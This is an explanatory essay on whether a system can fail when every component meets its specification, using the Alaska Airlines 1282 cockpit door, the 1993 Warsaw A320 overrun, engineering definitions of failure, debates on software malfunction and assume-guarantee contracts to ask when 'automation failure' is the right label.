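# System failure without component failure, and whether to call it automation failure

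## The question and its basic terms

A system can produce bad results for the people who depend on it even when every part works as its makers intended. These cases concern safety engineers and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) because the usual remedy is to replace the broken part, and no part is broken. When one of the parts is automatic, people tend to call the outcome an "automation failure". Researchers disagree about whether that name fits, partly because people use "failure" both for a machine that breaks and for one that works but gives disappointing results.

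*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) gives a small and fairly clear example involving a cockpit door. On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when it lost a door plug, a panel that fills an exit opening the airline does not need. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). The cockpit door flew open as air rushed out of the cabin at about 14,830 feet. According to van Paassen and colleagues, it slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. The cockpit door had not malfunctioned, because its designers had meant it to open by itself when the cabin suddenly lost pressure.

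If a hole opens in the fuselage behind the cockpit, the cabin air escapes first, and the higher-pressure air left in the cockpit pushes against the door and the wall around it. If the door stays shut, the difference in pressure can strain the aircraft's structure. Negroni (2024) explains in *Not Just the 737 Max* that manufacturers therefore added devices that override the electronic lock and let the door swing open. When the hole is in the cockpit itself, hinged panels open instead and the door stays closed. The locks were introduced as a security measure after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the same door has to keep intruders out and let air through. Negroni found this arrangement on nearly all Boeing and Airbus airliners, and the NTSB calls it an accepted industry practice.

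The problems lay in the circumstances around the door. A flight attendant had just got up to unlock the forward lavatory when the cockpit door struck her, bruising her arm and knee. She then struggled to close it. The blocked door trapped nobody because the lavatories were empty. The pilots and cabin crew had not known that the cockpit door could do this because neither Boeing's manuals nor the airline's mentioned it. Eight days after the accident, Boeing told operators about a change to its manual.

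Senator Tammy Duckworth (2024), a pilot, wrote to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, that the door's opening had also caused the crew to lose an emergency checklist and a headset. The NTSB attributes both losses to the rush of air out of the cockpit, presumably through the open door. The first officer found the checklist behind her seat after landing. The aircraft landed about 14 minutes after the plug came off, with eight minor injuries among the 177 people aboard.

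### Parts, specifications and expectations

A *component* is a part of a system that engineers can test against its own specification. The *specification* is the written statement of what the component must do and under which conditions. For example, when the cabin suddenly loses a large amount of pressure, the door release must let the door come free to relieve the pressure in the cockpit. An engineer could test this on the ground by lowering the pressure on one side of the door and watching the latch. If the specification required what the NTSB describes, the door on flight 1282 met it.

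A *system-level expectation* is what users, operators, regulators or the public count on the whole system to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. Several apply to a cockpit door: the public wants it to stop a hijacker, everyone aboard wants the fuselage to hold, and pilots expect to know how their own flight deck behaves. Duckworth pressed this last point in her letter, and a pilots' union representative made it to Negroni. But one pilot whom Negroni interviewed saw little reason for crews to get upset about a device that protects the aircraft and that they cannot control. So people may agree about what the door did and still disagree about whether it fell short, because they were counting on different things.

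A *fault* is a defect in a part, a design or a specification that can lead to a failure, though it may not do so immediately or ever. Four bolts should have kept the door plug from sliding upward, but according to the NTSB all four were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft in October 2023. The aircraft then made about 150 flights with this fault, while the plug crept upward by fractions of an inch. On the accident flight, the plug finally cleared its stops and left the fuselage. This was a *component failure*, meaning that a component did not do what its own specification requires, in this case stay in place.

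Faults in a design or a document are harder to identify, because someone has to argue that it should have been different. The missing entry in the manuals is a good candidate, and a door that swings into a space where cabin crew stand may be another. Van Paassen and colleagues classify the door under "design-induced failure", and one cause they give for such failures is that designers do not correctly foresee the context in which an automatic device will operate. That diagnosis seems only half right for the door. Its designers foresaw the loss of pressure, since the device exists only to respond to it. But they either overlooked or accepted that a person could be standing beside the lavatory and that the two pilots might not know what the bang behind them meant.

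A *system-level failure* occurs when the whole system departs drastically from what people expect of it, whether or not a component has failed. The word "drastically" comes from *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), in which Chiou, a researcher at Arizona State University, writes that failure implies an expected standard that is "drastically unmet". How large the shortfall must be, and who judges it, are separate problems. On a lenient reading, neither a bruised arm nor an unwelcome surprise is drastic.

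### Three definitions of automation

"Automation" is hardly more settled than "failure". Chiou lists three definitions in current use and says what each is good for.

- One goes by technology. It sorts machines by the kind or degree of technical ability they have, often to set mechanical systems apart from systems that learn. It helps engineers to explain what a new technology can do and what new worries come with it.
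- Another goes by work. Automation is a device that can function without continuous input from an operator. This helps to show why automation causes different problems in a workplace than other equipment does, since people do not have their hands on it all the time.
- The last goes by the relation between machine and person. Automation is a function that a machine performs and that a person could conceivably perform instead. This draws attention to what people expect of a machine compared with themselves.

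The definitions treat the cockpit door differently. By the technology definition it is barely interesting, as it is a mechanical release that learns nothing. By the work definition it plainly qualifies as automation, because it needs no operator. It also qualifies by the relational definition, because a pilot could in principle get up and open the door to let the air through. The fit is less comfortable there, since a pilot could hardly do so in the instant the cabin lost pressure.

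From here on, "automation" is used in its relational sense, to mean a machine or program that carries out a function a person did or could do. Chiou notes that this definition survives changes in technology because it is tied to that relation and not to any particular kind of machine. It also covers door latches, autopilots and hospital monitors, which matters when the trouble arises from several different kinds of device working side by side. But the definition is broad, and the more of a system counts as automation, the easier it becomes to blame the automation for whatever the system does.

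### Where the question comes from

The question in its present form goes back to Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. They were concerned with research method. Researchers in their field build models that predict how well people perform when automation fails, and test the predictions. But so little had been written about what "automation failure" means that it was unclear which failures make a suitable test. Skraaning and Jamieson argued that a definition that is too narrow or too broad limits what the models can explain. They went through three aviation events that the overly narrow definition handles badly, and then proposed a first taxonomy.

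In van Paassen and colleagues' summary of the taxonomy, elementary automation failures are isolated failures of automation or its components, while systemic automation failures arise in the interaction among automation equipment, logic and functions. The taxonomy also has separate categories for failures in the interaction between people and automation and for human and organisational slips. The systemic category is the contentious one here because it applies the name "automation failure" to cases where testing each device separately would reveal no fault.

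Chiou's was one of fifteen commentaries that followed. She asked whether it is useful to speak of automation failure when components work to exacting standards but, once combined, do not achieve what people more broadly expect. In hospital wards, for example, combining various health-monitoring devices can lead to alarm fatigue, in which staff hear so many alarms that they stop responding to them, and so to medical errors. This can happen even if each monitor sounds exactly when it should. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls such cases dysfunctional interactions, and Chiou repeats Leveson's complaint that they have received less attention than accidents in which a component fails.

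Chiou asks whether the description is *useful*. An accurate label can still do harm, for instance by leading investigators to look in the wrong place, and a loose one can still help engineers collect problems worth testing for. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) also discusses cases where automation "performs as designed" and a safety event still occurs, but it focuses on what the interface conveys to the crew.

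### Two questions and four combinations

Two questions hide inside the phrase "automation failure", and they are easy to run together. Did the system fail? And did the automation fail?

Chiou reports that "automation failure" is commonly understood to mean that a system that includes automation performs below a widely accepted standard. On that reading, a yes to the first question brings a yes to the second whenever the system includes automation. Van Paassen and colleagues use "failure" somewhat more narrowly, for faults in sensors, hardware or software and for automation that functions but does not provide its intended function. Someone stricter could reserve the term for devices that break. All three usages give the same answer for a dead sensor, but they differ on the cockpit door.

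The Alaska Airlines aircraft provides an example of every combination of component and system success or failure. The NTSB documented all of them except the blocked lavatory door. Each cell of the table names one component, and the system is judged by the expectation most closely related to that component.

| | System met the expectation | System fell short of it |
|---|---|---|
| Component worked | Cabin altitude warning: it sounded when the pressure dropped, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once | Cockpit door: it opened to relieve the pressure, but it struck a flight attendant, blocked a lavatory door and surprised the crew |
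| Component failed | Cabin pressure controller: a chip failed intermittently on earlier flights, the backup took over, and the cabin kept its pressure | Door plug: it left the fuselage because four bolts were missing, and the cabin lost its pressure |

The bottom row shows that the two questions are separate. The pressure controller is automation by any of Chiou's definitions, and it failed. Its warning light came on during four flights between delivery and the accident, probably because of a faulty microchip. The system did not fail, because the aircraft carries two identical controllers. Recordings from the two most recent of those flights show the second one taking over with no disturbance to the cabin pressure. The loss of the door plug was a serious system failure, but nobody would call it an automation failure, because the plug is a panel held in by bolts.

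Sorting cases into the top row takes more care than the table suggests, because whether "the component worked" depends on how finely one divides the system. The passenger oxygen masks dropped, and the NTSB concluded that all passengers and flight attendants were able to get oxygen from them. But investigators also found that 60 of the 62 oxygen generators above the seats had slipped out of position, and Boeing traced the problem to an adhesive that had failed on the pads beneath their straps. The generators still made oxygen, so the case belongs in the top row if the component is the oxygen unit and in the bottom row if it is the pad.

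The cockpit door is the hardest of the four cases to place. Someone who asks only that the aircraft land safely would move it to the left-hand column. Someone else might agree that the crew was let down but deny that the *automation* was responsible, since the latch did what its designers wanted and it was people who left it out of the manual.

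## What counts as a failure

Chiou remarks that failure implies an expected standard "drastically unmet." Applying this requires a standard, someone who sets it, someone who judges whether the system met it, and a size of shortfall that counts as drastic. For the cockpit door, the pilots supplied the standard and Senator Duckworth was one of the judges, but it is much harder to say how large a surprise would have to be to count as drastic.

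Chiou asks who sets and assesses an expectation, and suggests an organisation's own evaluators, the courts or society at large. She does not choose among them or give a threshold for "drastically". She also reports a common understanding of automation failure that omits that word: performance below a widely accepted standard or expectation. Under that understanding even a small miss counts, but many people must accept the standard. Her own gloss on "failure" excludes small misses, but perhaps only a few people need to hold the expectation. She may not have meant to contrast the two, since the common understanding is her report of how people talk about automation failure.

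The missing threshold may be deliberate. Discussing trust in automation, Chiou separates defining a concept from operationalising it, or making it observable and measurable. She thinks a good definition should work in many settings, while measurements depend on the setting. That seems right for failure too, because no single threshold could suit a cockpit door, a hospital ward and a telephone line. But anyone who applies the definition to one of them still has to choose a threshold.

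### Putting a number on "drastically"

An imaginary emergency telephone line promises to answer 95% of calls within 10 seconds. The authority that runs it tolerates a shortfall of up to 2 percentage points, regards one between 2 and 20 points as degraded service, and regards one of 20 points or more as drastic. A patients' group accepts the same promise and tolerance but regards a shortfall of 5 points or more as drastic. The table gives their verdicts on three months.

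| Calls answered within 10 seconds | Shortfall | Authority (drastic from 20 points) | Patients' group (drastic from 5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 1 point | Conforms | Conforms |
| 85% | 10 points | Degraded | Failure |
| 60% | 35 points | Failure | Failure |

The authority and the patients' group agree on what the line promised and on how many calls it answered in time. They still disagree about the month when it answered 85%, and would disagree about any result from just above 75% up to 90%. More data about the line would not settle this. Chiou's looser wording would settle it by removing the middle category and counting every result below the tolerated 93% as a failure. Without any tolerance, even 94% would count as a failure.

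The promise also depends on choices about measurement that are easy to overlook. A line that answers 94% of its calls over a year may have answered far fewer on New Year's Eve. A caller who waits 11 seconds counts the same as one who never gets through. Someone can make the shortfall look mild by choosing a long period and ignoring the length of the waits, or drastic by doing the opposite.

### Where engineers put the threshold

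Engineers often don't use a middle category. *Failure* (Del Frate, 2014), a doctoral thesis in the philosophy of technology, starts from what many engineers treat as the traditional definition. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, published it in its vocabulary in 1990: failure is "the termination of the ability of an item to perform a required function".

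Del Frate explains that "termination" means crossing a limit, not necessarily stopping altogether. His example is a safety valve in a chemical plant that should stop the flow of a fluid in 10 seconds, give or take 4. The valve is useless in an emergency if it closes too slowly, but can cause a dangerous pressure shock if it closes too fast. If it gradually becomes faster, it fails when its closing time drops below 6 seconds, even though it still closes every time.

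So for any one function, an item either performs within its limits or does not. The IEC distinguishes minor, major and complete failures, but Del Frate (2012) points out in *Failure of Engineering Artifacts* that these grades depend on which functions the item has lost and how many, not on how far it missed a target. The emergency line would therefore have failed at 85% just as it had at 60%. Someone still has to decide how large a deviation is acceptable, but they do so before anything goes wrong. This is an advantage, because people must argue about the limit when nobody yet has a reason to stretch it.

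The definition has a more serious weakness for systems made of sound parts. It requires the loss of an ability, and some systems never had the ability. Suppose that the planners of the emergency line badly underestimated the number of calls, and that it has answered only 60% in time since the day it opened. The line has lost no ability, so it has not failed in the IEC's sense. The IEC would say that it has a "fault", meaning the state of being unable to perform, not the underlying defect. In the glossary of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, "failure" means roughly what the IEC calls a fault.

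*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines failure in a way that handles such cases better. It defines a system's service as its behaviour as its users perceive it, and the system's function as what people intend it to do. A failure occurs when the service departs from the function. This can happen because the system does not comply with its specification, or because the specification did not describe the function adequately. In the second case, a system can pass every test that its specification calls for and still fail its users.

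Avižienis and colleagues call the defect in such a case a specification fault. They add that people may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Of the engineering definitions, theirs fits Chiou's question best, because it allows for a failure even if no one finds a broken part. But it doesn't specify whose intention determines the system's function when designers and users want different things.

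Avižienis and colleagues would call each late answer on the emergency line a timing failure. In their scheme, the line as a whole suffers a dependability failure when such failures become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The 95% promise is therefore already a statement of how many timing failures people will accept. Avižienis and colleagues also count degraded service, such as slow or emergency service, as a partial failure rather than as something short of failure.

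### Function, specification and material

Del Frate's thesis goes on to argue that engineers use "failure" for three separate things.

- In a *function-based* failure, an item loses the ability to perform a required function. This is the IEC's notion.
- In a *specification-based* failure, an item loses the ability to perform as specified, provided that people have operated it under the conditions for which it was designed.
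- In a *material-based* failure, the material or shape of an item changes permanently, so that it can no longer perform as specified or is much more likely to reach that point.

Del Frate tests these notions on a real case, a stainless steel tank on a trailer that carried chemicals. Investigators found severe corrosion inside it, most likely because someone had washed it with water containing bacteria and had not dried it straight away. The tank had not leaked. One engineer called this a clear failure, but others who later discussed the case held that the tank still functioned properly. Del Frate thinks they were using different notions of failure. The steel had decayed, so there was a material-based failure, but the tank still held fluid. There was no specification-based failure, because the tank had been exposed to conditions it was not designed for.

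Del Frate then varies the story to show that the three notions are independent. If a bad weld leaves a crack at the very top of the tank, and the owner never fills it that high, the tank does not meet its specification but still does everything the owner asks of it. If someone instead fills a sound tank above its limit, the liquid may expand on the road and leak through the joints. The function has then failed, although the steel is intact and the tank still meets its specification.

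The overfilled tank comes closest to Chiou's question, but there is an obvious place to look for the cause because someone broke a rule by filling the tank too high. Chiou's cases are harder because every device may have stayed within its limits.

Engineers also judge whole types of product, which requires other standards. In the early 1980s Ford wanted garages to send back no more than 1.6 of every 100 units of a new ignition module. Returns went so far above this that Ford issued a recall, even though many modules worked well in cars driven in colder regions. The Sinclair C5, a battery-assisted tricycle, went on sale in January 1985 and sold so badly that production stopped by September. Critics complained that it gave little protection in a collision and had no reverse gear. Del Frate observes that the C5 would still have been a failure as a type even if every tricycle had been excellently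 made.

Engineers have no common definition of failure, which is unsurprising given how many standards they use. In *Towards a trans-disciplinary concept of failure for Integrated Product Development*, Del Frate, Franssen and Vermaas (2011) surveyed the definitions that engineers had proposed and checked them against four criteria for a definition that different disciplines could share. None met all four.

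### Small breaches with grave results

The word "drastically" is a problem when a tiny shortfall does terrible harm. Suppose the emergency line answers 94% of its calls in time, and one of the late calls is about a man whose heart has stopped. The operator picks up after three minutes, and he dies. Neither the authority nor the patients' group would call that month a failure, because the line missed its target by only one point, but the man's family certainly would.

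Avižienis and colleagues grade failures by the harm they do. A failure is minor if its harm is about as great as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude greater. They apply this scale only to failures that have already occurred. If harm also decided whether a shortfall counted as a failure, the verdict would depend on luck. The same three-minute wait would be a failure if the caller was dying but not if he had dialled by mistake.

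People expect the line to answer most calls quickly, and they also expect it never to leave anyone waiting for minutes. The second expectation has to cover every caller, because nobody can know in advance which one is dying. A three-minute wait falls far short of it, whatever the call is about.

This keeps Chiou's wording intact and makes sense of the family's verdict, but it is open to abuse, because after any accident someone can invent a standard that the system drastically failed to meet. The reply works only if people held the expectation beforehand. The reply also means that some deaths will not count as failures of the line. If the operator had answered after 11 seconds and the man had died anyway, it would be hard to name a standard that the line had drastically missed.

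### Unreasonable expectations

The word "expected" is a problem because people can expect absurd things. Del Frate mentions a mountaineer who complained publicly that his iPod had gone silent on the way up Mount Everest, although Apple's specifications gave a maximum operating altitude of 3,000 metres. Another of his sources says that if a truck built to carry one ton collapses under 25 tons, nobody should call it a truck failure.

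Expectations can also be too low. The software engineer Chillarege proposed that a failure occurs when a product does not meet the customer's expectation or the customer cannot do useful work with it. Under this definition, an emergency line could reduce its failures by lowering callers' expectations, without improving its service. Yellman, another engineer, objected that customers may be happy with a product that performs demonstrably below its specification, which engineers would still call a failure.

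A written requirement can also be unreasonable. Avižienis and colleagues describe a planned replacement for the air traffic control systems in the United States. The original requirement allowed complete outages of only 3 seconds a year, but a new contract in 1994 allowed 5 minutes. A single one-minute outage in a year would have exceeded the old limit but not the new one. Avižienis and colleagues treat an unjustifiably high requirement as a fault in the specification, because it raises costs and can cause the whole project to fail.

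The natural reply is to count only reasonable expectations. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) judges a device by what one "justifiably expects" of its type, so a cheap dart gun need not shoot as straight as an expensive one. Harmful side effects are judged similarly, by whether they are avoidable. A car that squeals horribly is malfunctioning because cars do not have to squeal. Exhaust fumes are not a malfunction as long as every comparable car emits them, but Floridi and colleagues expect that judgment to change as cleaner vehicles become available at similar cost.

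This works well for cars and cameras, which can be compared with many others, but it helps less with a system that has no close equivalent. Floridi and colleagues also admit that a full account would have to explain what makes an expectation justifiable. Product law faces much the same problem in defining what safety people are entitled to expect. The reply is still good enough to dismiss the mountaineer's complaint, but it does not allow a system's operator to dismiss every unwritten expectation. People who dial an emergency number, for example, can reasonably expect an answer even though they have not read its service contract.

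### Whether software can malfunction

All of this assumes that a system's parts can fail, which some people doubt of software. *When Good Software Goes Bad* (2014), a conference paper, describes the theory that software cannot be broken. On this theory, programs do not wear out, so any bug that appears later must have been a flaw in the original design or its implementation. If that is right, an accident involving software might never include a software failure.

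Floridi and colleagues defend a careful version of this view that distinguishes two kinds of malfunction. A *dysfunction* occurs when a particular object does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type, as when a worn starter motor sometimes fails to start the car. A *misfunction* occurs when an object can do its job but also has an unwanted and avoidable side effect, as when a camera takes good pictures but overheats.

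An object dysfunctions when it does worse than normal objects of the same type. But every copy of a program contains the same instructions, so no copy can dysfunction unless the hardware goes wrong. A copy cannot misfunction either, because every other copy has the same side effect. Floridi and colleagues allow only that a program as a type can misfunction, compared with another program, actual or possible, that does the same job without the side effect. They imagine a word processor that restarts whenever someone switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, while a rival program does not restart. Even then, they trace the trouble to an error in the design or specification.

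Floridi and colleagues illustrate the argument with a program that should multiply two numbers but adds them, because the programmer wrote the wrong operation. Nobody notices when it returns 4 for 2 and 2, but it also returns 8 for 3 and 5, instead of 15. They argue that one should judge it as an adding program, which works perfectly, and that the mistake is the designer's.

This argument changes the standard. A program can hardly fall short if the standard is whatever its code instructs the machine to do. But if the standard is a written specification that calls for multiplication, the program fails as soon as someone tests it with 3 and 5, which is a component failure in the ordinary sense. So even if Floridi and colleagues are right about the word "malfunction", it does not follow that software always meets its specification, or that all the parts worked in every software accident.

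Floridi and colleagues discuss a real case that is harder to classify. In December 2007 the makers of EVE Online, a multiplayer video game, released an update containing a file called boot.ini. The operating system on players' computers used a file of the same name to start up, and after the update several thousand computers would not start. Floridi and colleagues deny that any copy of the update misfunctioned, because every copy would have done the same. By the usual test, the update was a component failure if its specification required programmers to leave the operating system's files alone, but it may have conformed if the specification didn't mention them. Either way, the affected players reasonably expected their computers to work after a game update, and that expectation was drastically unmet.

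De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, think the argument presupposes that a program is a self-contained unit and that its engineers use it to control completely what a machine does. In their view neither is true any longer, because software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many other parties help create and run it. A program's performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error.

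Software ageing is a weaker example than it seems. Avižienis and colleagues describe programs that gradually use up memory or leave files locked until they slow down or stop. A copy that has run for weeks may well perform worse than one just started. But Floridi and colleagues could answer that any copy would deteriorate the same way after the same time, and Avižienis and colleagues themselves trace ageing to faults that arise during development.

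A case where the software environment differs is harder to answer. Suppose two people install the same program, and an update to another program makes the first one unusable on one of their machines. Floridi and colleagues would look for the error in the updated program, as they do when a faulty compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) spoils correct code. But the updated program may also meet its own specification. De Haas (2025), in a note also titled *Can't software malfunction?*, concludes that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why it failed or who could have anticipated it.

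## Why a system can fail when every part meets its specification

Two programs can each meet their specifications and still leave someone with a computer that does not do what they need. Whether a system works depends on its parts, how they fit together, and the world around them.

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system is for, has a compact way of writing this down. Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), which separates the *machine* that engineers will build from the *environment*, the part of the real world that matters to the project. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a set of course definitions taken from the paper, includes three kinds of statement.

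- A *requirement* (R) describes how the customer would like the environment to be because of the machine.
- *Domain knowledge* (K) describes how the environment is anyway, without the machine or in spite of it.
- A *specification* (S) describes what the customer wants in terms that engineers can implement directly, so as to help satisfy R.

The engineers then have to show that S and K together imply R:

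S, K ⊢ R

In other words, R must be true in every situation in which S and K are both true. Take a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, which is R. The turnstile can't count the people inside, but it can release its barrier once for each coin, which is S. Getting from S to R also requires K, which is that visitors can enter only by pushing the barrier, and only one at a time.

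The zoo may not get what it wants even if the turnstile meets S.

- K may be false. For example, two children may squeeze through on a single push.
- Nobody may have passed R down in full. The zoo may also have wanted wheelchair users to get in without help, but not have told the turnstile's designer.
- The specifications may not fit each other. One supplier's coin slot may send a very short electrical pulse, while another supplier's lock ignores pulses that short. The visitor pays and the barrier stays locked.

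If K is false, the argument from S and K to R is still valid but has a false premise. In the other two cases the argument is invalid, because S and K could both be true while R is false.

### A false assumption at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw at 72 knots. It hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. Two of the 70 people aboard died, one of them a pilot.

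An A320 slows down on a runway using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers and reversers can be very dangerous in the air, so the automation on this aircraft allowed them to deploy only when sensors indicated that it was on the ground.

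- The spoilers needed compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears, or wheels turning faster than 72 knots on both.
- The reversers needed compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears.
- In their normal mode, the brakes needed the wheels on both sides to be turning at more than 80% of a reference speed that a computer worked out.

Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes. The pilots could not override the conditions for the spoilers and reversers.

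The requirement was roughly that pilots could use all three devices once the aircraft was running along the runway. The braking logic meets this requirement only if an aircraft running along a runway always presses down on both main gears or spins the wheels on both. The aircraft at Warsaw did neither for nine seconds.

The pilots had heard a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and were flying about 20 knots faster than normal to be safe. But they now had a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit. They also banked right to counter a crosswind, so the right gear touched down first, 770 metres along the runway. The pilots thought both gears were down and selected full reverse thrust, but the reversers did not respond. The left gear touched down at 1,525 metres. The spoilers were fully up two seconds later, the brakes began to work after about four seconds, and the reversers reached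 full power after five. By then the aircraft had too little runway left to stop on the water-covered surface.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, explains why one gear registered the landing and the other did not. At 152 knots the wings still carried about 51.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight, which left 7.3 tonnes on the wheels. This was enough to compress one shock absorber, but compressing both required 12.6 tonnes. He estimates that the braking devices would have started about four seconds late even with the wings level.

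Leyman, an aeronautics professor with past connections to Airbus, also calculated where the aircraft would have stopped under different circumstances. He had to estimate some of the aerodynamic values from experience, so the distances are approximate. He assumed 2,830 metres of available runway.

| Change to the landing | Distance from start of runway to a full stop |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
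| Tyres grip as on an ordinary wet runway, but braking still starts late | 2,910 m |
| Braking starts as soon as one main gear and the nose gear are down | 2,745 m |
| Airspeed and tailwind at the limits in Lufthansa's manual, with wings level | 2,225 m |

Either of the last two changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway, though different braking logic would have left only 85 metres to spare. Leyman says the different logic would have stopped the aircraft at 2,510 metres, but that figure also assumes normal grip. He also thinks the aircraft would have stopped at around 2,350 metres if its tyres had not been aquaplaning (skimming over the water). That estimate seems too optimistic, because he assumes that one fast-spinning main wheel would have released the spoilers. The aircraft needed fast-spinning wheels on both sides, and its left wheels were in the air.

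The Polish investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions. They added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of the brakes, and that its operations manual told pilots too little about how much more runway a fast landing would need. They found the aircraft serviceable, although three of its four main tyres were considerably worn. The accident is a good example of automation that followed its logic when the assumption behind that logic was false, even though people also made mistakes.

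It is harder to say whether the designers should have made that assumption. Airbus allowed pilots to add 15 knots to their approach speed when they expected windshear, while Lufthansa allowed 20. According to Leyman, the logic worked up to 23 knots above normal, but flight 2904 was 29 knots above normal at a height of 50 feet. The assumption was safe for pilots who followed either manual, but Lufthansa's limit left a margin of only 3 knots, which is very little in gusty weather. The designers' assumption therefore depended partly on what an airline put in its own manual.

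### Requirements that no part receives

Engineers write specifications partly so that other people don't have to think about the environment. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a specification as a restricted kind of requirement that lets someone build the machine "without further environment knowledge". This is useful because a programmer can write the software for a turnstile lock without studying how families behave at zoos. But the programmer is then unlikely to notice if the specification omits something.

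Hospital alarms show how a requirement can be missing even when every specification is sensible. Suppose a hypothetical ward has 12 beds, with 5 monitoring devices at each. Each device's specification allows one false alarm every two hours, which a manufacturer could reasonably consider low. Together, the 60 devices can produce 30 false alarms an hour, or one every two minutes. If a nurse needs three minutes to check each one, false alarms take up 90 of the 120 minutes that two nurses have between them each hour.

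The hospital needs its nurses to respond quickly to real alarms. The total number of false alarms on the ward affects this, but none of the device specifications includes that total. Someone could set a limit for the ward, say six false alarms an hour, and divide it among the devices, so that each could give one every ten hours. But a manufacturer doesn't know how many other devices the hospital will buy, and the hospital may not know how each manufacturer chose its alarm thresholds. Making every monitor less sensitive would also be risky, because a monitor might then miss a patient in trouble.

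The cockpit door had a similar gap, since no amount of work on the latch would have put an entry in the pilots' manual.

Large projects make such gaps more likely because they divide the work in several ways at once. In *Contract Theories*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015) note that different teams work on different aspects of the same system, such as its function, safety and timing, while outside suppliers build its subsystems independently. A requirement that involves all of this work can easily be left unassigned.

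### Contracts between parts

Mismatched specifications are the easiest of these problems to handle, because engineers can often find the mismatch on paper. One method is to write an *assume-guarantee contract* for each part, which states what the part expects from its environment and what the part itself must do (Incer Romeo, 2022, *The Algebra of Contracts*). Each part's environment includes all the other parts.

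A component meets its contract if it delivers its guarantee in every environment that satisfies its assumption. The contract does not restrict what the component does in other environments, so two parts can both conform while the system they form fails.

Suppose a gas detector reports to a controller that can shut off the gas supply. The controller requests a reading every few seconds. The detector's specification requires it to reply within 5 seconds. The controller's specification requires it to shut off the gas after a dangerous reading, but assumes that the reading arrives within 3 seconds. The controller discards later readings as out of date.

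| Time until a dangerous reading arrives | Detector | Controller | Gas supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Conforms | Conforms by shutting off the gas | Off |
| 4 seconds | Conforms | Conforms although it discards the reading | Stays on |
| 6 seconds | Fails | Conforms although it discards the reading | Stays on |

If the detector takes 4 seconds to reply, it is within its limit, but the controller is no longer guaranteed to shut off the gas. The room may fill with gas even though both parts meet their specifications. Testing each part separately won't reveal the problem, because the detector replies within its limit and the controller always shuts off the gas when it receives prompt readings.

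Testing the two parts together may not reveal the problem either. If 2% of replies take between 3 and 5 seconds and the rest are faster, a tester who tries 50 readings has about a 36% chance of seeing no late ones (0.98 to the power of 50). But an engineer who compares the two contracts can see the problem at once. The controller's contract should accept every reply that the detector's contract allows, but it doesn't accept those that take between 3 and 5 seconds. The detector's supplier could fix this by guaranteeing a reply within 3 seconds, or the controller's supplier could fix it by accepting readings up to 5 seconds old.

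Some researchers treat the assumption only as a condition, so the controller has no requirements to meet if the reading is late. In contract-based design, the controller's surroundings must also satisfy the assumption, so an engineer should not connect this controller to this detector. Both parts meet their specifications under either treatment, but under the stricter one the design is wrong even if a late reading never occurs.

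*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) combines many versions of this idea in one mathematical theory. Its examples are the requirements for a parking garage and the timing of software in cars. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) had already applied contracts to more than a component's basic function. This matters for the gas detector because its readings may be accurate but come too late.

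Timing can also cause trouble between parts that do the same job. On A320s with a certain type of engine, Airbus found that each engine's computer determines separately whether the aircraft is on the ground or in flight. In one case, the two computers did so at slightly different moments while the left main gear was bouncing, so the reverser doors on one engine stayed open and the engine stayed at idle. This can happen without an error in either computer if the pilots select reverse thrust after touching down and then decide to take off again.

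Contracts help only with assumptions that someone has thought to write down. They also work best when there is someone to negotiate with. A manufacturer can ask its supplier for a faster detector, but it can't negotiate environmental conditions such as the wind at Warsaw.

### How small allowances combine

Nearly every specification allows some failure, delay or error, because perfect parts are impossible or too expensive. An allowance that is harmless within one part can cause serious problems for the whole system.

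Suppose a payment must pass through ten computer services and fails if any of them is down. Each service meets a specification of 99.9% availability, which allows about 9 hours of downtime a year. If the outages are independent, all ten services are working 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0%, of the time, so customers are unable to make payments for about 87 hours a year. For the whole chain to reach 99.9%, each service would need to be available about 99.99% of the time, with less than an hour of downtime a year.

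Total downtime depends on how much the ten services' outages overlap. If they never overlapped, the total would rise only slightly, to nearly 88 hours. If they all happened together, say because the services shared a power supply, the total would fall to about 9 hours. With a backup, overlap increases downtime instead. If either of two services can handle the payment, and their outages are independent, both are down at once for only about 32 seconds a year. A shared power supply could raise this to about 9 hours.

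Slow replies add up in a similar way. A large website may need answers from 100 computers before it can show a page. If each computer is slow once in 100 requests, the chance that all 100 answer quickly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The other 63% of pages are slow, even though every computer meets a target of answering 99% of requests quickly. For 99% of pages to be fast, each computer could be slow only about once in 10,000 requests.

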